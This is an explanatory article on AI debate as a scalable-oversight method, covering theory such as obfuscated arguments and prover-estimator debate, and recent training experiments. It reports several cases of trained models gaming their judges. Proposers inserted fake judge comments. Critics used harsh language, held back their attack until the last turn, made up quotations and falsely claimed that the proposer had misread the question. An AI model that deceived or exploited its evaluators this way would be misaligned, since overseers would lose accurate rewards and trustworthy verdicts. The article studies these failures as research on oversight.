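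Judges may also lack the concepts that an argument needs. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. After some exchanges, the dispute narrows to whether one statement follows from three others, all about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows basic logic can check the inference without understanding these terms. If the debaters agree on the three premises and the conclusion follows, Alice has lost. She can't move on to another step, because she claimed that this was the *first* flaw.

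This works because mathematicians have made the rules for using these words explicit. A doctor may sense that a patient looks seriously ill, or an engineer that a design is fragile. These judgments may be just as well founded, but a layperson has no rules for checking them. The debater would have to convince the judge that the concept itself is sound, and Irving and colleagues accept that this may be impossible.

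Evidence that has to be added up causes a different problem. Suppose ten studies each give weak support to a medical treatment. A debate examines one line of argument, so Bob can attack the weakest study and ignore the other nine. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice should summarise the evidence and state her confidence in each point, so that Bob can win only by showing that she overstated one. This works perfectly when the pieces of evidence simply add together, but the researchers are not sure it works in general.

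The critic in the discussion with Irving and colleagues pointed out that even a well-calibrated Alice will be too confident about some of her points and not confident enough about others. Bob can study half of her points for twice as long, then attack the one she overstated most. The rule therefore puts answers that rest on many weak points at a disadvantage. Short debates may similarly favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. If an AI system has to defend software it wrote, it can prove in a sentence that the program is fast, but not that the design is good, so training may favour fast programs over well-designed ones. Irving answered that this could also be called a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of", and that what matters is whether it produces misleading answers or merely less precise ones.

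Some questions have no agreed answer to check the judge's verdict against. Irving and colleagues say that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may not give up a mistaken first reaction. They suggest choosing subjects on which people answering alone are known to be biased, and measuring whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. That test requires agreement about which answers are biased. Without that agreement, self-play can still reward the winner of each debate, but optimal play then reflects what persuades the particular people the developer chose as judges.

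### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with a perfectly reliable judge if neither debater can show the judge where an argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They discovered how serious it was by having people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics.

Barnes and Christiano's early debates had several faults that better rules could address. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Barnes and Christiano found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments.

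They use RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits, to illustrate the problem. Mathematicians can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She picks a number $X$ and argues that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose, and he faces the same choice again. The judge eventually checks one small range, finds no factor there and has no reason to doubt her.

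Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate in practice, since Alice's argument looks odd and a judge could learn to distrust it. But the same trick works for almost any false claim $F$. Alice chooses a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Because $F$ is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. It is claim 1 if $A$ is false and claim 2 if $A$ is true, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each claim again, which gives four claims with one error. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims and still only one error, so a judge who checks one claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

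An honest Bob can say only that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is sound. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and the honest arguments were no simpler. Two of the honest arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side.

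A strong Go player may sense that the opponent's position is lost but fail to find the winning continuation, and so lose the game. This does no harm to Go, because finding the continuation is part of playing well. But when a debater senses that the opponent's answer is wrong and loses because they can't show why, the debate has rewarded the wrong answer.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments in which the debaters could find a flaw if there was one, or for arguments that would hold up despite a few flaws. Efficient debaters therefore reach only the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA roughly covers questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check. This is a large loss, because much of debate's appeal was that nobody would have to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that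 the version of an argument a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Making the doubter give probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the size of his error, and otherwise she loses it.

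Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older form of debate, Bob picks a part to challenge and misses the false one 90% of the time. Now he gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one must be false. His estimates are therefore consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a part and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

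$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

On average, Alice earns nothing. If all ten parts are true and she knows it, a dishonest Bob may give the same estimates, but then she gains 0.1 every time. Her average reward therefore differs between the two cases, which the judges of the physics debates could not tell apart.

The difference of 0.1 is small, and it shrinks when the argument depends on more parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be $\rho$-stable, which means that changing the probability of every part by at most $\epsilon$ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\epsilon$. A chain of 100 necessary steps has $\rho$ = 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion. They contrast this with a drug that two thirds of all studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to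 overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is only 4.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice with a stable argument can get an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels she divides the claim into. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero using not too much more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find its flaw.

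These results need several assumptions:

- Alice must be able to answer every smaller question in her own argument correctly. If she knows something only by intuition and cannot break it down into claims she can also answer, she is not guaranteed to win.
- A stable argument has to exist. When every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of error.
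- Human judgement decides the last step and must be right there, so the protocol does nothing about belief bias.
- Training has to reach an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. This is less symmetrical than self-play in Go, where copies of one program play the same game from both sides.

The effort required of Bob could also be large. With $\rho$ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and Bob's estimates must be accurate enough to keep a liar's reward below that figure. In the proof, his effort grows with the square of the required accuracy and with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each level. The second factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained network might need much less effort.

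A July 2026 revision corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had introduced into the main theorem. Barnes, commenting on the original announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praised the formal work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated lies but cannot recover true answers for which nobody has a stable argument.

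### When losing debaters gamble

When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has the same reason to take risks as a losing Go player, but the debater may do so by lying.

Suppose the judge privately scores debates from −1 to 1 and Alice wins if her score is above zero. She is behind and can either reply honestly or make a misleading claim that Bob has a 70% chance of exposing.

| Alice's move | Her possible scores | Chance of winning | Average score |
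|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | −0.2 for certain | 0% | −0.20 |
| Misleading claim | 0.5 (30%) or −0.8 (70%) | 30% | −0.41 |

Training favours the misleading claim if only winning counts, and the honest reply if the reward is the graded score itself. But with these numbers, the misleading claim becomes the better choice even under graded scoring once it succeeds more than 46% of the time, so graded scores discourage lies only when Bob and the judge catch enough of them.

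Gambling can be useful too. Irving and colleagues note that a losing debater may look for a subtle argument with a small chance of being important, which a judge would want to hear. It is also harder for people to give a graded score than to say who won, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask for such scores.

Barnes and Christiano encountered a related problem when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

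Their solution is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which honest probabilities have the best average result. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater's average advantage is

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx 0.020 - 0.106 = -0.086$$

The exaggeration gains a few points in most debates but loses far more in the rest. Debaters must then train to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

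### Models that stand in for the judge

Irving and colleagues argue that the model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can be less capable than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating. They also argue that developers can check the model's predictions by showing people the same debates. But each check covers only the debates produced at that point in training. As the debaters improve, they may start using arguments that the model and people judge differently, so the checks have to continue throughout training.

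Most research now uses language models as judges in place of people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for instance, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models weaker than the debaters. This makes large experiments affordable, but the results may not hold for human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were more accurate than language models under every set of rules it tested. Today's models are much stronger, but even a more accurate model can make errors that debaters learn to exploit in training.

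A version of the handwritten-digit experiment published in 2026 compared a frozen judge with judges that learned from the debaters' current play. It divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge saw four. The frozen judge was a small network trained on randomly chosen cells. In debate, one debater named a digit and revealed two cells to support it, and an opponent revealed two cells to undermine it. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system names a digit and chooses all four cells unopposed. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a computer could find the exact best play against the frozen judge.

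The table shows how often the class named was correct. In the first column of results, no strategy is used, and the class named is the one the judge favours on average over every possible choice of cells.

| Images | Average over all choices | Consultancy, best play | Debate, best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Clothing, altered to remove simple clues | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
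| Small colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Consultancy became less honest as the player improved, because a stronger player could find the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. Debate largely prevented this, but it was barely better than averaging over all the choices, and slightly worse on the photographs. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by stopping the other player from exploiting the judge's mistakes. There was little sign that the judge learned anything new from the exchange.

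Other judges kept learning during the experiment. After each batch of games, the algorithm adjusted the judge towards the correct label, and the players then searched for their best moves against the updated judge. When these judges could also see the class that the players named, they correctly classified 94.4% of the digits and 75.5% of the altered clothing images under consultancy, compared with 94.1% and 76.1% under the best debate rules. Debate's large advantage disappeared because the judge no longer had such obvious weaknesses to exploit.

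Some of the improvement in consultancy may have come from weaker play, since players facing a learning judge searched only 1,296 options. But weaker play cannot explain all of it, because consultancy against the frozen judge never exceeded 93.6% on the digits or 72.5% on the clothing at any strength of play. However, the frozen judge also couldn't see the class that the player named.

The result is weaker evidence about debates in language. A judge can usually learn something about an image from randomly chosen cells, but would rarely find the answer to a question about a book in randomly chosen lines. The players could not invent evidence, and the small networks may have been unable to use the opponent's choices. Training the judge also required the correct label for every image, which is why Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed in 2018.

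## What happened when language models were trained to debate themselves

Researchers have trained language models to debate copies of themselves about mathematics problems and about stories that the judge could not read. They knew the correct answers, so they could check whether the winning debaters were right. Most of these experiments were small. In the largest, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, adding a critic kept a weak judge reliable for much longer, although the critic also learned to mislead the judge.

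### Debates about a hidden story

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained versions of the company's Claude 2 model to debate using QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They kept two answers to each question, and the same model wrote an argument for each. The judge, another model, could not see the passage, only the two arguments and any quotations in them, which a program checked against the original text. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward, and the other received an equal penalty.

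The debaters became better at winning debates. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge given no arguments stayed near 67%. The gain seems to come from training the judge, because a given judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilful.

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find a link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates to make its probabilities reliable. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech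 without seeing the opponent's, then one reply.

The training method, a variant of direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of speeches for the same side. Each time the debater in training had to speak, the program sampled two versions and continued the debate from both. Two opening speeches with two replies each lead to four finished debates. A speech's reward $r$ is the judge's average confidence in its side at the end of the debates that contain it. The method then teaches the model to prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

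$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ was 7. If the judge's confidence averages 0.7 after one speech and 0.5 after the other, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%. The standard method would record only that the first speech did better.

The debater won 31% of its debates against other saved versions before this stage and 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were correct. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultant won 36% of verdicts before training and about half afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate.

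To find out why debate did better, the researchers showed the judge the consultants' speeches in several ways. The figures are averages over all saved versions of the models.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for both answers, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seeing both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the first row and the last, so at most 2 could come from debaters answering each other. Verdicts were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-round debates. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because debaters would expose flaws in each other's arguments, but this experiment gives little evidence that they did.

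The opponent may have mattered more during training. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, whereas the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, apparently because the consultants had learned more tricks that worked on only one judge.

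Some of the improvement may come from the judge seeing more of the text, since a judge who can't read the story benefits from any genuine quotation. A bigger limitation is that the debaters were assigned their answers, and half of all speeches defended a wrong one. Training could therefore make the models more persuasive, but the experiment could not show whether it made their own answers more honest.

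### Letting the model choose its answer

In 2026, two groups trained models on mathematics, using a proposer to write a solution and a critic to attack it. The proposer chooses its own answer, as Irving and colleagues intended, so training can change how often that answer is right. The critic still has an assigned side, since it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution.

One group used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The models worked on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. In the shorter version of the game, the critic spoke once. In the longer version, the proposer could reply, but the critic had the last word. The group compared both versions with two forms of training without a critic, one in which the same judge rewarded solutions directly and one in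 which the reward depended on the correct answer.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both debate runs did better than the run trained on the judge's unaided verdicts and worse than the run trained on correct answers. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge recognised correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

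At the same time, the verdicts became less reliable. After the first 50 training steps of the longer game, the Llama judge was right much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer game, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same change happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

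It may seem odd that the proposer improved while the judge got worse. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. What matters to the proposer is therefore the gap

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic then lowers these figures to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them six times as often as wrong ones, so training still rewards the proposer for solving the problem. However, the verdicts are now nearly useless for telling whether a particular answer is right.

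These results are preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, so the order of the four runs could change with more seeds. The group had also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for its single-player baseline. The critic's behaviour is better established, since it appeared with both judges. The training was also very short compared with self-play in Go. A run of 100 steps cost about $250 and contained 51,200 debates, while AlphaGo Zero played almost 100 times as many games in its first three days.

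### A frozen judge at Google DeepMind

The other group, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), worked with stronger models and harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of new problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

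Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had almost mastered its problems before training began. They suspect this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. In their own experiment, both roles had plenty of room for improvement.

After the proposer gives a solution and the critic replies, the judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1 - r$. If six votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit, so the game is effectively zero-sum. The critic has nothing to gain by admitting that a solution is correct, because each vote for the proposer lowers the critic's reward.

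One network plays both roles and learns from both. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one until there is a verdict. This lets it compare several criticisms of the same solution, which makes it easier to identify what earned the reward.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals

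$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones, so $a - b$ is the same gap that matters to the proposer. The share of all solutions that are correct is $p$, and the share that the judge accepts is $q$. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct:

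| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Misled by the proposer | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Misled by the critic | 35 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 64% | 0.45 |

In the second row, the judge accepts almost everything, but its accuracy is still 73% because most solutions are correct. The correlation shows how poorly the judge now distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can be used to detect exploitation of the judge by either player.

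The actual experiment produced these peak accuracies on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on correct answers. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation and the proposer's accuracy fell. Adding a critic maintained the correlation for much longer and kept accuracy near its peak. This is useful because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

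The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks, because it rests on three runs without a critic and four with one, which differed in their word limits or instructions. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

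Slower training could by itself have delayed exploitation of the judge, which may explain why the debate runs stayed stable longer. To keep the two players stable, these runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A run without a critic on the same schedule would show how much of the benefit comes from the debate.

The solutions give some evidence that the critic helped. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted unjustified steps. In the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks.

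One weakness of the baseline may be easy to fix, because a developer might be able to filter out fake comments. But when Kenton and colleagues tried other simple changes, having the judge compare two solutions and having the proposer write short numbered steps, both did worse than the original baseline.

They also trained on only a fifth of the problems. The model then did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised when it was rewarded for correct answers, but the gap was smaller when the reward was the judge's verdict. Their explanation is that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If that is right, a trick that works on a few training problems may soon spread to all of them.

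### Whether the debaters went in circles

Irving and colleagues worried that models trained by plain self-play would cycle through strategies without improving. A steady win rate cannot rule this out, because two players can produce the same win rate whether they are improving together, standing still or cycling. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, which pairs saved versions from different stages of training. They paired proposers and critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run apart.

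Both the proposer and the critic improved at first. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics won more often against a fixed proposer for roughly the first quarter. Neither trend clearly continued after that, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles.

This test is the most direct evidence so far on whether debaters trained by self-play cycle through the same strategies. In a fast cycle, each side would keep finding replies to the other's latest strategy, so comparisons between neighbouring versions would keep showing progress. The test could still miss a slow cycle, because it covers one run and compares only versions that are close together.

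Cross-play also can't measure how exploitable the final proposer is. Neighbouring critics may all overlook the same weakness, and Kenton and colleagues did not train a new critic solely to beat the finished proposer. The poker programs of 2016 were almost evenly matched against each other but lost heavily to a method designed to exploit them.

### What the critic learned to do

Debate was stable only because Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge tended to favour longer criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The acceptance gap predicts this, because if the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions alike, being right no longer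 increases the proposer's reward.

The main runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, although it could reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Go also corrects for the order of play, but it does so by giving the second player 6.5 extra points, which leaves both players free to make any legal move. A word limit rules out longer arguments, which may include the explanation of a subtle error.

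The reward also influenced the critic more than its instructions did. In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. They pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but they also complained about supposed ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real.

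The same effect was helpful in the proposer's case. When Kenton and colleagues instructed it to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about its usual peak accuracy. They describe this as a fairly mild test. A model that learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

The critic behaved worst in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The critic then began making up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. It emphasised these claims with bold and capitals, and easily swayed the judge.

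Unlike a bluff in poker, these lies were about a text the judge could read, and they worked because the judge did not check it. A program that compares quotations with the original text, like the one Anthropic used in 2023, would catch invented quotations but not a false claim about what the question means.

Giving the proposer a further turn helped this weaker judge. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critic, became less reliable with a critic alone, and were least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the extra turn, accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and a single criticism. The proposer did not use its reply especially well, since it also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

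With the normal judge, the extra turn did not help in early tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that replies made the verdict neither better nor worse in code and logic debates between models that had not been trained to debate. A reply may help mainly when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge is too weak to notice.

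Kenton and colleagues also asked whether the critic lacked the ability to do better. They kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly stating whether a solution was right, but progressed slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The main obstacle therefore seems to be convincing the judge, whose verdicts may be too inconsistent or too hard to change.

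Part of the difficulty is that the judge is supposed to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number. A judge who recognises a flaw may therefore still have to solve the problem. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step, so this experiment gave up some of debate's intended advantage.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by a critic that lies, because users would only ever receive the proposer's first answer and the critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible, whether or not it is right. This is a reasonable defence as long as correct answers keep winning more often than wrong ones. But it means giving up the hope of Irving and colleagues that both debaters would be honest at equilibrium, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence.

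### An attempt that did not learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits a claim into smaller ones and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. They used questions from QuALITY and started both players from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Larger language models labelled the final claims as true or false.

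Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed during training. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Somewhat longer runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into something ordinary training can learn, and they argue that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to establish this. Training in the main setup lasted up to 100 rounds, and the prover was updated only once every five rounds, so it received at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou themselves list model size, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the failure.

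The estimator's behaviour also suggests that the players were too weak to test the protocol's incentives. In an example from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 for every claim, although it could read the passage. Under the original rules, a prover that could distinguish true claims from false ones could have gained about 0.5 each time by saying whether the estimate was too high or too low. The prover did not make these gains, which suggests that it lacked that ability or had not yet learned to use it.

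Guan and Hou also made the estimator's task easier than it is in the protocol by training it directly on true-or-false labels, but it still failed to become well calibrated. The study shows that very small models have trouble with the basic skills of dividing a claim and estimating probabilities. It provides little evidence about whether stronger models would play the game honestly.

Theory gives some support to the broader concern that a good equilibrium may be hard to learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. The debaters in this model do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to work it out from the verdicts.

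The paper also proves that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. In some cases, the best learner makes only $d$ mistakes if every verdict is reliable, but $k$ wrong verdicts can force it to make a number proportional to $d \times k$. With $d$ = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, 100 wrong labels would lead to not many more than 100 mistakes. These are constructed worst cases, so they do not predict how often a language model would have this problem.

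### Did winning more go with being right?

The experiments give different answers depending on who was winning and what restrained them.

| Training | Who learned to win | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, debate | Debaters with assigned sides | No clear effect for a given judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Debaters with assigned sides | The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points |
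| Arnesen and colleagues, consultancy | Consultant | The judge's accuracy did not improve |
| Qwen3-30B, debate | Critic | The judge rejected more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy rose |
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Proposer | The proposer's accuracy rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic with word limit | Both, early in training | The proposer's accuracy rose and stayed near its peak |
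| Kenton and colleagues, critic without word limit | Critic | The proposer's accuracy collapsed |
| Guan and Hou, prover-estimator debate | Neither | No clear improvement |

Without an opponent, convincing the judge did not reliably mean that a model was right. In the Qwen3-30B experiment, the proposer became more accurate when it was rewarded based on the judge's unaided verdicts. But the consultant that Arnesen and colleagues trained won more verdicts without making the judge more accurate, and in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. With an opponent, the proposer usually had to become more accurate to win, but the critic often did not. A rising win rate can therefore mean that a player has become either more accurate or more misleading, and a developer needs other evidence to tell which.

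All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of the reward in their debate runs, but could still use them to check whether each version of the game was working. Without known answers, a developer would notice a critic that won every debate, but might miss a judge that was slowly becoming less reliable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using the answers of a more powerful model, which takes no part in training, in place of the correct ones. This could work where the stronger model is more accurate, but on a contested moral or political question its answer would only be another opinion.

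The judges in these training runs were also language models, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about science and technology rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The debaters had not been trained to win debates, so the study does not show whether people would be fooled by a critic that had learned to bluff.

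Training on questions without agreed answers has begun, though in the related form of a tournament rather than a debate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity: Self-Rewarded Moral Argumentation Makes Language Models Decisive but Pliable* (2026), a model writes eight answers to each moral question, then judges them itself, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but a model can consistently prefer the worse argument, and moral questions have no answer key that would reveal the mistake.

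## What a trained opponent contributes

In Go, both players have the same task, so a program is evenly matched against a copy of itself. A proposer and a critic have different tasks, so it is less obvious what would make them evenly matched, or whether the critic needs to learn at all.

### Equal strength in unequal roles

Irving and colleagues rely on a shared network to keep the debaters evenly matched, so that neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. This works when both sides have the same role, but a network that acts as both proposer and critic performs two different tasks and may be much better at one. It might write a convincing program that it cannot test, or spot a gap in a proof that it could not have written. Using a larger network does not necessarily restore the balance. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models gave answers that were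 harder to criticise, but also became better critics.

Kenton and colleagues add that two roles in one network may interfere with each other's learning. Separate networks would avoid this but take twice as much memory.

In a debate with a critic, a proposer should win when its solution is correct and lose otherwise. The two should therefore not have equal chances of winning by default, as equally strong Go players do. If 70% of the proposer's solutions are correct, it should win 70% of its debates, so winning half is too few. Even a proposer that wins 70% may be winning some debates with wrong solutions and losing others with correct ones.

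### Move order and komi

Go gives the second player extra points, called komi, to offset the first player's advantage. In debate, the advantage may instead lie with whoever speaks last. Irving and colleagues explain that in their game with handwritten digits, the second player can always ignore the opponent's latest pixel and play as if moving first, so moving second is never worse.

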